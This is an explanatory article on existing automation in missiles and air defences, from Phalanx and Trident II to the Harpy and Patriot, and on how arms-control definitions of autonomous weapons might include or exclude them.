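# Existing automation in strategic weapons and the problem of defining autonomy for arms control

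## What automation, autonomy and a treaty definition mean for weapons

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate, but they have not agreed on a binding definition. In September 2026 the treaty's group of government experts adopted a working description in paragraph 25 of its report, which is not part of any treaty. Defining these weapons is difficult partly because long-range missiles, the defences against them and the networks that warn of an attack have carried out tasks without human input for decades. A definition written with future machines in mind also has to include or exclude these older ones.

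The Phalanx, a simple case, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects a ship against missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. The US Navy first installed one in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. The Navy's public fact sheet, *MK 15* (2021), describes a gun that detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on a missile, then checks whether the missile has been destroyed. The Navy uses both "automatically" and "autonomously" for this, a few lines apart. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that more than twenty other countries have adopted the gun.

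Definitions differ on whether a gun that reacts to a target's speed and heading is an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, lists guns of this type as examples. Britain's defence ministry would not have counted them in 2017, because its doctrine that year reserved the term for a system "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction". Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) quote that doctrine in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

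### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers sometimes sort machines into automatic, automated and autonomous. An automatic machine, like a robot arm in a factory, responds mechanically to its sensors, follows a fixed procedure and cannot handle unexpected situations. An automated machine handles some variation but follows prewritten rules, so a person who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous machine, in the strict sense of the British doctrine, works from a general aim and chooses among several courses of action. Its overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

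Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it is hard to determine which category a system belongs to, and that specialists disagree about the boundaries. One reason is that the categories are based on how sophisticated a machine's internal workings are, which is a matter of degree. This sophistication also has little to do with how freely a weapon selects its targets. A landmine has the simplest kind of control system, a single if–then rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilogrammes, detonate. Yet nobody chooses its target in advance. A person does choose the target of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, even though its computer uses a model of the world to compare possible actions against a goal and find the quickest and most energy-efficient route.

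Other ways of separating automatic from autonomous systems have not worked much better. At a Geneva meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), one speaker proposed that automatic systems follow deterministic rules while autonomous systems reason with probabilities, but expected future military systems to combine the two. Randomness is also a poor test of autonomy, since a robot vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle is slightly unpredictable but still very simple. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money.

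### The task and the technique

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) treats "automated" and "autonomous" weapons as interchangeable for legal purposes, on the grounds that a weapon can be crude in design and still do all of its own targeting. The task (finding an object, classing it as a target and firing) is separate from the technique that performs it, and most existing weapons that do their own targeting run on simple, rule-based software.

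Such software compares what the weapon's sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signal, a shape, or a speed and heading. The result is either a match or no match. Target-recognition software has worked this way since the 1970s, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. The Phalanx's rules test whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a set range.

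With machine learning, programmers supply examples instead of rules. They might give the software many labelled pictures of tanks and school buses, and it finds statistical patterns that distinguish them. Engineers can see the inputs and outputs but have trouble following the steps between, so they also have trouble predicting how the model will handle an input unlike its training data. Researchers once altered a photograph of a lion in a way people could not notice, and the software labelled it a library. A model that keeps learning after deployment may also learn something its makers never intended.

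Boulanin and Verbruggen found that, for these reasons, machine learning in weapons was still only experimental in 2017. That description is now out of date. The ICRC lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends, and Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments.

Under a definition based on a weapon's task, a gun keeps the same classification when its makers replace its programmed rules with a neural network. That may be a strength or a weakness, depending on what the definition is for. The gun does the same job, but its crew may no longer be able to predict what will make it fire.

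### The critical functions

Autonomy is easier to grade function by function than for a whole machine. A missile that steers itself raises far fewer objections than one that picks its target, and the ICRC built its approach on this difference. In March 2014 it brought together government experts from 21 states and 13 individual specialists. There was no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, so for the meeting it defined them as weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 it had grouped these into two functions, selecting and attacking, and counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection.

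This definition deliberately includes weapons already in service. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) explains that states could then examine what makes some existing weapons acceptable and which new developments might raise concerns. For defensive weapons, it identifies a few constraints: a single task, targets that are mostly objects and vehicles, limits on area and time, and a person who can switch the weapon off. A companion statement, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016), presents the definition as an umbrella term to help frame discussion, not as a list of things to ban.

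Under the ICRC's current, more exact wording, a person activates the weapon, and sensor readings that fit a generalised target profile then trigger the use of force, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The weapon need not use AI. The definition covers mines, close-in guns like the Phalanx, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which fly over an area in search of a target. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already defined, and decision-support software, which informs or recommends a human decision to use force but does not apply force itself.

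The word "select" remains ambiguous. In Sari's example, an operator tells a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain description, and the weapon finds one. If selection includes choosing the description, no such weapon selects its targets entirely by itself, whereas if it means only finding a particular vehicle, the machine does all of it, but only because the definition ignores the human contribution. The same ambiguity applies to weapons that carry a stored target profile, and a government could argue with some plausibility that its crew selected the targets when they loaded the profile.

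### How much a person does

The campaign organisation Human Rights Watch named three arrangements for human control over attacks, and its terms remain in use. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each attack. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the machine may proceed by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, nobody is in a position to intervene.

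The middle arrangement, human supervision, is the hardest to judge from outside. The ICRC holds that a supervisor needs an accurate picture of the situation, enough time to act, and some physical means of intervening. Often there is too little time. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report on the systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles. According to the report, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. The tank's crew can turn such a system off but cannot veto a particular shot.

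The same hardware can also operate under different arrangements of human control. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, to do everything from detection to firing by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes, so the firm revised it to offer all three arrangements as modes. DODAAM said every customer had chosen the mode in which a person must enter a password and give the command to fire, according to a July 2015 BBC article cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen.

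### What SIPRI counted in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to establish how common such weapons were. Their data stop in April 2017, so the figures are history, but they give a sense of how much automation was already in place before the recent advances in AI. They collected 381 military systems, deployed or in development, from twelve countries. They worked from industry guides, company websites, press reports, interviews and even YouTube videos, looked for at least three independent sources on each system, and graded the reliability of what they found. Of the total, 175 systems carried weapons, 195 did not, and 11 were unclear. In 154 they found autonomy in at least some part of targeting:

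| What the system could do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Help a person, who then decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Help a person, with no clear evidence on whether it could also attack by itself | 31 |
| Engage targets without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Find targets for others (unarmed, or armed status unknown) | 24 |

The ICRC later described all 154 as weapon systems, which overstates the number by up to 24. The 49 that matter for most definitions were mainly defences for ships, bases and vehicles, generally under human supervision. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by themselves.

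The count of 49 is a minimum, with a large gap for strategic weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen left out guided munitions, including cruise missiles and torpedoes, mostly because collecting the data would have required a separate study. They also found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries.

### What a definition does, and what it can turn on

In arms control, a definition determines which weapons a rule covers, which it exempts, and what an inspector would have to establish.

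Exemptions dominate the argument because few of the 89 countries are likely to sign a treaty that bans their air defences. The obvious remedy is a definition narrow enough to exclude those systems. The ICRC instead proposes a wide definition with different rules for different weapons within it. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, along with those that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and supervision. A Phalanx could then fall within the definition and remain lawful under conditions. A narrow definition would also allow the Phalanx, but it would place no conditions on the other weapons it excluded.

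Compliance would be hard to verify however a treaty defined autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen call autonomy a "diffuse" technology that is hard to track and measure because it depends mostly on software. An inspector can count missile launchers, but might not learn from examining a Super aEgis II which mode its owner uses in wartime.

Definitions in circulation turn on capability, purpose, technology or the human role, often on more than one at once. (Boulanin and Verbruggen sort them into three groups and admit that their scheme is "hardly ideal".)

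A capability test classifies a weapon by what it can do. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by Sari, covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A gun with an automatic mode meets that test even if its crew never uses the mode. Britain's 2017 wording was also a capability test, but it was so demanding that existing weapons did not meet it. The problem with a less demanding test is that a software update may be enough to make a weapon meet it, since, as the ICRC points out, autonomy in the critical functions could be added to any weapon.

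A purpose test classifies a weapon by what its makers or users intend it to do, so two physically identical missiles could be classified differently. American policy has such a test for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage" targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The evidence of intent is in design papers, training and doctrine, and the state that wants the exemption holds most of it.

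A technology test would cover only weapons that use AI, or only those that learn. It would directly address the worry about unpredictable software and exclude most older weapons. But a manufacturer could avoid it by using hand-written rules to get the same behaviour, and an inspector would need access to the code.

The last possibility is to define the weapon by what people do while it operates. This comes closest to what many critics object to, the absence of human judgement at the moment of attack. But under this definition, whether the Super aEgis II is autonomous depends on its settings at the time. An operator who approves every recommendation a computer makes is also still formally in the loop. The ICRC lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the reasons why human supervision is not a complete solution.

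### Four questions to put to any weapon

These tests can classify the same weapon differently, so it helps to describe the weapon before labelling it. Four questions cover most of the points on which the definitions disagree, and they apply to cruise missiles, interceptor batteries and launch-control networks.

1. Who fixes the target, and how precisely? A person may enter a set of coordinates, pick out one particular ship, or specify only a class of objects, such as anything that approaches within a certain range of speeds.
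2. What does the machine then do? It may only steer, or it may also search, compare what it finds with a profile, rank several candidates and fire.
3. Can a person stop it, and in how many seconds?
4. Which technique does it use: fixed rules or a learned model? If the model is a learned one, does it keep changing after deployment?

A landmine's designers set the range of weights that will detonate it, but they do not choose a particular target. The mine follows one rule, detonating when something within that range presses on it, and nobody can intervene in the instant before. It would not count as autonomous under a test based on technology, though few weapons would have a stronger claim under a test based on the human role.

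## Missiles: from fixed coordinates to searching for a target

People fully specify the target of a submarine-launched nuclear missile before launch, even though the missile is far more complex than a landmine. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) divides guided weapons into those that fly to a location and those that home in on an object by its signature, such as the noise of a propeller or the heat of an engine. The first kind hits whatever is at the chosen location, while the second must detect a target before it can home in. The longer a target-seeking weapon can search and the wider the area it can cover, the less its operator decides about what it will hit.

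### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile burns its motors for a few minutes and then coasts under gravity, so nearly all the steering has to happen early. The American submarine-launched Trident II steers mainly by inertial guidance, which needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes track direction, and a computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity and the velocities to get position.

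Errors also accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by one hundred-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the computed speed is wrong by about 1.8 centimetres per second after three minutes of thrust. After another 25 minutes of coasting, the position error is about 26 metres, by a simple straight-line calculation.

A submarine adds a larger error, because its crew may not know exactly where they are. Naval Gazing (2022), a naval history blog, reports that the earlier Trident I had to stay accurate even when its submarine had gone 30 days without a position update, since updating risked detection by the Soviets. The missile corrected for this error by sighting a star during its flight. Taking several sightings would have required complicated equipment, but engineers at Kearfott realised that a single well-chosen star was enough. In the blog's example of a target at the North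 Pole, the pole star is almost directly above the target, so the star's height above the horizon gives the distance to the target and its bearing gives the direction.

A Trident II flight goes roughly as follows:

1. The submarine passes targeting data to the missile's guidance system before launch.
2. Three rocket stages burn in turn while the computer steers by its inertial sensors.
3. Once those stages have dropped away, a camera looks out through a window at the chosen star, and the computer corrects its estimate of position and direction.
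4. The remaining section, called the post-boost vehicle, manoeuvres and releases the warheads one at a time, each on a path to its own target.
5. The warheads fall without further guidance.

The star the camera looks for depends largely on the target and less on brightness, according to Seapower's *Q&A with Steven J. DiTullio, VP, Strategic Systems, Draper*, an interview with an executive at the company that designs the guidance. While the missile releases its warheads, the control system also keeps the exhaust from disturbing them, according to *Lockheed Martin to build submarine-launched nuclear ballistic missiles* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The missile can carry up to 12 warheads. *Trident D5*, by the research institute CSIS, puts its accuracy at 90 metres, meaning that about half the warheads should land within that distance of the aim point.

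Nobody can recall the missile after launch. Range officers can destroy an American missile by radio during a test flight, but missiles on patrol carry no such receiver, partly because an enemy might learn to use it. The missile therefore flies for about half an hour without human control. During that time, its onboard systems only handle steering and timing. It has no sensor to search for a target, so it could not detect that the target had moved.

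### Cruise missiles and stored maps

A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, and arms treaties define it in roughly those terms. Some fly for several hours, long enough for errors in inertial navigation to make them miss, so they check their position along the way.

Terrain matching does this using the elevation of the ground. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and a barometric altimeter measures its height above sea level. Subtracting the first from the second gives the ground's elevation. As the missile flies, these elevations form a profile of the terrain, which the computer compares with a stored elevation map to find the best fit.

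Image matching is more precise. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (Irani and Christ, 1994) explains how the American Tomahawk does it. Analysts pick a scene from reconnaissance photographs, often taken weeks or months earlier, and reduce it to a coarse grid. Each cell records only whether that patch is brighter or darker than its surroundings. Near the scene, a camera in the missile photographs the ground, using a strobe light at night, and the computer reduces each picture in the same way. It then compares the result with the stored grid at every position and counts the matching cells. About half the cells match by chance at a wrong position, and the count should be highest at the right one.

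Shadows, seasonal changes and camera angles can produce a higher peak in the wrong place. An older version of the system took three pictures and accepted a position only if at least two were consistent with the missile's known motion. The newer version shifts the scores from successive pictures to allow for the missile's movement and adds them together. The score at the correct position grows with each picture while the false peaks average out, so the computer can find the position even when no single picture is enough to identify it.

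This is pattern recognition applied to the landscape, much like what a weapon might use to recognise a tank. A definition of autonomy based on technique would have trouble telling the two apart. Irani and Christ call the Tomahawk "autonomously guided", though people have decided where it will strike. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), planners for an older model had to identify a route that was within range, clear of obstacles and covered by usable terrain and image maps, and then identify specific aim points on the target.

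People have more control over newer Tomahawks in flight. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a Block IV missile photographed the ground, sent the image to fleet headquarters by satellite and then circled to await instructions. It also changed targets in mid-flight when ordered to. According to CSIS, the Block IV can loiter for hours. Loitering alone is a poor sign of autonomy, because this missile circles while people decide what it should do next.

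Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could take unattended navigation much further. The programme's existence is well documented, and the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review listed an "undersea autonomous torpedo" among Russia's developments. However, the information about its performance comes mostly from Russian claims. President Vladimir Putin announced intercontinental range in March 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor. A 10,000-kilometre journey at 100 kilometres an hour would take more than four days, much of it out of ordinary radio contact. Russia has not published how the torpedo would navigate, whether anyone could stop it, or whether it would search for a target on arrival. It may simply travel to set coordinates, in which case it belongs in the same category as the cruise missiles, even though the Pentagon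 review calls it autonomous.

### Locking on before launch

Coordinates are of little use against a moving aircraft or ship. A homing missile carries a seeker, usually a radar or heat sensor in its nose, and steers by what the seeker detects. If the seeker can already detect the target at launch, the operator selects one object, the seeker locks on to it, and the missile follows it.

TWZ's *Infrared seeker for APKWS guided 70mm rockets unveiled* describes a recent example. The operator points a laser at the target until the rocket's heat seeker locks on, then fires. The rocket guides itself to the target, so the crew can turn to another.

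Radar-guided missiles differ in where the radar beam comes from. In semi-active homing, the launching ship or aircraft illuminates the target and the missile steers towards the reflection, so switching off the beam can crudely call off the attack. An active missile carries its own transmitter, which adds cost and weight. Palumbo (2010), a technical survey of homing guidance, describes such a missile as "self-sufficient and autonomous" after lock-on. Here again, "autonomous" refers to steering, since someone has already chosen the target aircraft.

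After an operator locks a missile onto a target, the seeker must still distinguish that target from the flares and decoys it releases. Designers have spent decades improving this ability. If the seeker fails, the missile may strike the wrong object, but the seeker was still meant to follow the one the operator chose.

### Locking on after launch

A small missile can carry only a small radar, which has a short range. If the target is distant, the seeker has to find it in flight, and the operator relies on an expectation of what the seeker will find. Germany already used this method in the Second World War with its Wren torpedo, which ran straight for 400 metres before its two underwater microphones began listening for a propeller.

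A modern anti-ship missile such as the American Harpoon works on the same principle. The crew estimate where the enemy ship will be when the missile arrives. The missile flies low over the water towards that point by inertial guidance and switches on its radar as it gets near. Its computer compares the radar returns with stored criteria, selects one as the target and steers the missile into it. More elaborate seekers rank several detections by how well they fit the expected position and speed, then use a thermal camera to select the one that most resembles the target.

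In air combat beyond visual range, a pilot may never see the enemy aircraft, even in a picture. Computers identify it from radar data, the pilot decides to attack, and the missile flies to a point in space before its seeker starts searching for the target. Lipton (2023) reports in the *New York Times* that homing weapons generally cannot be recalled after firing. The pilot therefore controls the attack through the timing and direction of the shot, which should leave only the intended aircraft in the seeker's view.

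Some critics argue that a missile like this selects its own target. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, on this reading, autonomous weapons have existed for about three-quarters of a century and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Their reply shows how many weapons such a broad reading would cover, which matters to governments, but not that the reading is wrong.

Their better argument is that, in practice, a homing missile is useless unless the operator knows the specific target. The missile has little fuel and a narrow view, so it will probably miss if no target is in front of it when the seeker switches on. Their example is the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that homes in on the signals of enemy radars. With a range of 90 kilometres and a speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour, it spends about four and a half minutes in the air.

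The United States similarly argued, in a September 2025 paper that Sari quotes, for leaving lock-on-after-launch weapons out of the definition of an autonomous weapon. It said the operator generally fires such a weapon when he or she "anticipates" that it will find the intended target. In their June 2026 draft, UN negotiators likewise exempted a system when people determine its specific target or group of targets.

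A "group" of targets can be a whole column of tanks. Scharre and Horowitz describe an American bomb that scatters small guided weapons over such a column, each with its own seeker. The crew choose the column, and the weapons select individual tanks within it. The crew must already know the column is there, because the bomb cannot search several kilometres of countryside.

But the argument from waste depends on limited fuel, and designers can add more. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk that flew towards a ship's expected position and then weaved across the area, searching with passive and active radar. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile family, it could also climb briefly after locking on to get a better fix. Scharre and Horowitz class it as a loitering munition, not a homing missile. A long-range Harpoon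 of the same era could fly a cloverleaf pattern if it did not detect its initial target, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The end of the Cold War stopped that model, but the Navy put its guidance into rebuilt older missiles.

### One missile, two shots

The difference between a missile finding the operator's target and finding one of its own can be quantified. A subsonic anti-ship missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would need six minutes to cover the 90 kilometres to a warship that can do 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour. That distance is within reach of a Harpoon, whose maker gives a range of more than 67 nautical miles (124 kilometres), according to Defense Industry Daily's *Ships Ahoy! The Harpoon Missile Family*.

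For the first shot, the crew fire on a sighting four minutes old, and the missile's seeker switches on ten minutes after the sighting. For the second, they fire the same missile on a sighting nearly two hours old, and the seeker switches on two hours after the sighting.

If the warship may have turned in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the delay. The area of the circle grows with the square of the delay, so a delay twelve times as long makes the area 144 times as large. Assume there is one other ship for every 1,000 square kilometres, each moving at up to 15 knots, and that the seeker cannot tell ships apart. The middle row shows a one-hour delay for comparison.

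| Delay | Warship could have moved | Other ships could have moved | Area to search | Other ships expected there | Chance that the first ship found is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 5 km | 270 km² | 0.3 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 56 km | 28 km | 9,700 km² | 10 | 10% |
| 2 hours | 111 km | 56 km | 38,800 km² | 39 | 3% |

The last column gives the chance that the missile meets the right ship first. If there are *k* other ships in the circle and the search is equally likely to meet any ship first, that chance is 1/(*k* + 1). Averaged over other ships scattered at random, with *N* expected in the circle, it becomes (1 − e^−*N*)/*N*. This overstates the missile's chances because it assumes enough fuel to search the whole circle. A seeker that scans a strip 20 kilometres wide would have to fly 485 kilometres to cover the one-hour circle, well beyond the range of a basic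 Harpoon, and the warship would keep moving during the search.

Whether the operator chose the target depends on the standard used. Under a strict standard, the operator must be certain that no other ship has entered the circle. With the ten-minute delay, that requires a sighting that showed no other ship within about 14 kilometres of the warship. With the two-hour delay, the distance rises to 167 kilometres. Under a looser standard, the missile need only be likely to hit the intended ship. The probability of this falls to 50% after about 24 minutes, or after 77 minutes in waters with a tenth of the traffic. Past that point, the operator has chosen an area, a time and a description of a ship rather than a particular ship.

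Therefore, no fixed number of minutes could mark the boundary. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) modelled weapons searching for moving vehicles and boats in more detail and reached a compatible result. The main factor was the density of false contacts, meaning real objects that the weapon could confuse with the target. A weapon with a simple seeker needed a new position report every 30 seconds, accurate to 500 feet and delayed by less than 2.5 seconds, to find a 40-knot target nine times in ten among false contacts 3,000 feet (914 metres) apart. Each such report resets the elapsed time in the example above, so a data link can keep an operator's choice meaningful over a long flight.

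Telling ships apart was a practical problem for navies long before it became a legal one. Nyland (1979), in *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, calculated that uncertainty over which ship was which limited missile attacks more than the ships' defences did.

Both shots use the same missile with the same software, so a test based on capability cannot distinguish them, and one based on purpose would depend on the crew's orders and the age of the last sighting. Sari accepts that a lock-on-after-launch weapon begins to select targets if its user widens the search so far that any member of a class is an acceptable target.

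### The Harpy

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars to attack. Before launch, its user programmes a patrol area and loads a library of hostile radar signals. The Harpy flies to the area and circles, scanning for radar signals. If it detects one that matches the library, it dives on the transmitter without human confirmation. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

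The Harpy's manufacturer says that users can launch it without knowing where any target is. This distinguishes it from the HARM, which also homes in on radar signals. The Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's; the difference is mostly that the Harpy can stay in the air much longer. Using a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, Scharre and Horowitz calculated that a Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long as a HARM. An undated article by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) gives a figure of up to nine hours.

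People still do much of the targeting. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be. But they do not know which radar the Harpy will strike, or what stands beside it. This matters legally because an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and Sari argues that nobody can do so properly until there is an actual target. A Harpy has no actual target until after launch, when the only remaining check is a comparison of signals.

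The PMK-2 sea mine releases a torpedo that homes in on a passing ship, rather than exploding where it lies. Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that Russia and China had the mine in service, and they consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine.

The four questions from the previous section sort the main types like this:

| Weapon | Who fixes the target, and how precisely? | What does the machine do? | Can a person stop it? | Technique |
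|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II | People set a point for each warhead | Steers, sights a star, releases warheads | No | Fixed rules |
| Land-attack Tomahawk | People set a route and an aim point | Steers and corrects its position | By data link on Block IV | Fixed rules |
| Missile locked on before launch | A person picks out one object | Follows it | Usually not, unless it needs an outside radar beam | Mostly fixed rules |
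| Missile locked on after launch | A person expects one object, or a group, in a small area | Searches briefly, compares, attacks | Generally not | Mostly fixed rules |
| Harpy | People set an area and a library of signals | Searches for hours, compares, attacks | Not once it is searching, on Scharre and Horowitz's account | Fixed rules |

Where a person can intervene, the time available depends on how long the missile flies. It may be hours for a Block IV Tomahawk but only seconds for a short-range missile.

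### Seekers that learn from images

The last column of that table is beginning to change. In 2000 the National Academies described two American cruise missiles that were due to have automatic image recognition. Software that learns a target's appearance from examples is newer.

There is little public evidence on such seekers. The main case in Sari (2026) is Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb. Its manufacturer, Rafael, announced deep-learning target recognition for the bomb in 2019. According to Rafael, the software learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike. The pilot selects the type in flight and assigns a target to each bomb. Near the target area, the bomb compares its camera images with the learned characteristics and homes in either by itself or under human supervision.

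Used in this way, the bomb attacks a target that a person has chosen. The case is harder when the bomb cannot find that target. Rafael said that the user's policy and rules of engagement would determine whether it could then attack another, and that a later upgrade might let it select a secondary target automatically. A change in rules and software could therefore allow the same bomb to select a target that no person had chosen.

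Sari also contrasts the Harpy, which recognises a hostile radar by the transmission that makes it a target, with image recognisers, which rely on visual features that usually accompany a target such as a missile launcher. The reliability of an image match depends on how well those features indicate the actual object. Sari also worries that software might adjust its own target profiles or its threshold for a match. Rafael's description of learning "ahead of the strike" does not establish that the SPICE-250 does this in flight, and CEPA found no evidence of self-learning, fully autonomous weapons in battle.

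Jamming gives armed forces a reason to build more target recognition into the missile itself. A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force describes a plan by US Special Operations Command for a small fire-and-forget missile that drones could launch where satellite navigation does not work. The summary links the missile to AI-driven computer vision. Operators cannot call back a missile that is flying without radio contact.

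The National Research Council found that a slight ability to reject false contacts hardly helped a simple seeker, and that the rejection rate had to reach about 60 or 70 per cent to make a real difference. Suppose the seeker in the anti-ship example used machine learning, always recognised the intended warship and rejected 80 per cent of the other ships. After an hour's delay, its chance of finding the right ship first would rise from 10 to 44 per cent, and after two hours from 3 to 13 per cent.

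Better target recognition makes a missile more likely to hit the ship its operator chose, but it also makes a long-range shot based on an old sighting less likely to be wasted. The risk of waste was the reason operators aimed homing missiles at known targets. The improvement also depends on the other ships looking different. A seeker trained to recognise a class of frigate may reject every tanker in the area and still be unable to tell the frigate the crew saw from another of the same class.

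## Air and missile defence systems that can fire on their own

The subsonic missile in the anti-ship example takes six minutes to fly 90 kilometres, but the target ship's crew cannot detect it for most of that time. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile skimming the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. Navies and armies automated their defences mainly because crews have so little time to respond after detecting a missile.

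### The seconds available

A radar can first detect a low-flying object at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 111 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres a second, two and a half times the speed of sound, covers it in 33 seconds.

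Suppose the ship fires an interceptor that flies as fast as the supersonic missile. If the defence takes six seconds from detection to firing, the two meet about 11 kilometres away. If the interceptor misses, the ship can fire again six seconds after the miss, and the second interceptor meets the missile 3 kilometres away. If the crew deliberate for an extra 20 seconds before the first shot, it meets the missile less than 3 kilometres away, leaving no time for a second. Six seconds is realistic, as *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) gives it as the approximate response time of several short-range defences, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1.

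Ballistic missiles are faster but visible from further away. One with a range of 300 kilometres reaches about 1.7 kilometres a second and is in the air for around four minutes, so a radar that detects it 100 kilometres away gives about a minute's notice. An intercontinental warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometres a second, so it travels 70 kilometres in the ten seconds a person might spend reading a screen. If it descends at 23 degrees from a height of 100 kilometres, it hits the ground in about 37 seconds. A defence may have to wait until this stage to tell the warhead from light decoys, which the air slows more.

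Satellites and distant radars can warn of a long-range attack many minutes earlier. That gives people time to decide whether to permit firing, but hardly enough time to consider each warhead individually.

### One engagement, step by step

Air defences differ in range and purpose, but most go through the same sequence:

1. **Detection.** A search radar receives an echo, and the computer checks whether it could be a real object and not noise or waves.
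2. **Tracking.** Further echoes give the object's speed and heading. The computer assigns it a track number.
3. **Classification.** The computer compares the track with its target profiles. It may also send a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.
4. **Threat ranking.** The computer works out which object will arrive first. A missile 25 kilometres away at 850 metres a second is due in 29 seconds, so it ranks above one 20 kilometres away at 250 metres a second, which is due in 80.
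5. **Firing.** The computer chooses a launcher and calculates where the interceptor should meet the target. Depending on the mode, it then waits for a person's approval or fires.
6. **Damage assessment.** The radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still coming, in which case the defence may fire again.

Most problems with these systems come from classifying targets. The system may fail to engage a missile that flies slightly slower than expected or comes from an odd angle if the target profile is too narrow, while a profile that is too wide can match friendly and civilian aircraft. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because airliners do not answer military codes and a friendly jet may have a broken transponder.

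### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Most of these systems have a manual mode, which keeps a person in the loop, and an automatic mode, which someone has to switch on and which a person then only supervises.

Navies developed the Phalanx gun and other weapons of its generation after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles in 1967. In automatic mode, an operator watches the gun and can halt it. If its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, a supersonic missile can cross that distance in under two seconds, so the meaningful human decision comes earlier, when someone enables automatic fire. A British minister told Parliament in November 2014 that "a human is required to authorise weapons release" with systems such as Phalanx. The minister did not specify whether that meant authorising each burst of fire or enabling automatic fire, and only the first would keep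 a person in the loop.

Aegis is a much larger system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred objects at once. In manual mode, officers in the ship's combat information centre judge what each object is, and the captain decides whether to fire. Bode and Watts report that Aegis can also run automatically in certain circumstances, which would matter most against ballistic missiles or many missiles at once.

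Patriot is a mobile land-based system with two operators in its control vehicle. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends targets and the operators decide. In automatic mode, a person must still make the final launch decision according to CSIS, but according to other research cited by Bode and Watts, the system can open fire without further human action once the crew have set it to "ready". Operators then have a few seconds to veto a shot. The United States used the automatic mode in both wars against Iraq, mainly because of the threat from ballistic missiles.

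According to Bode and Watts, since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, thinks the law has minimal effect and that a "warm body" at the controls is enough to satisfy it.

### The S-400 and Moscow's missile defence

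Much less is public about the Russian systems. The S-400, a long-range system in service since 2007, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds from detection to firing and can engage up to 36 targets at once. These figures suggest extensive automation, but they do not show what operators must approve or how often crews use an automatic mode.

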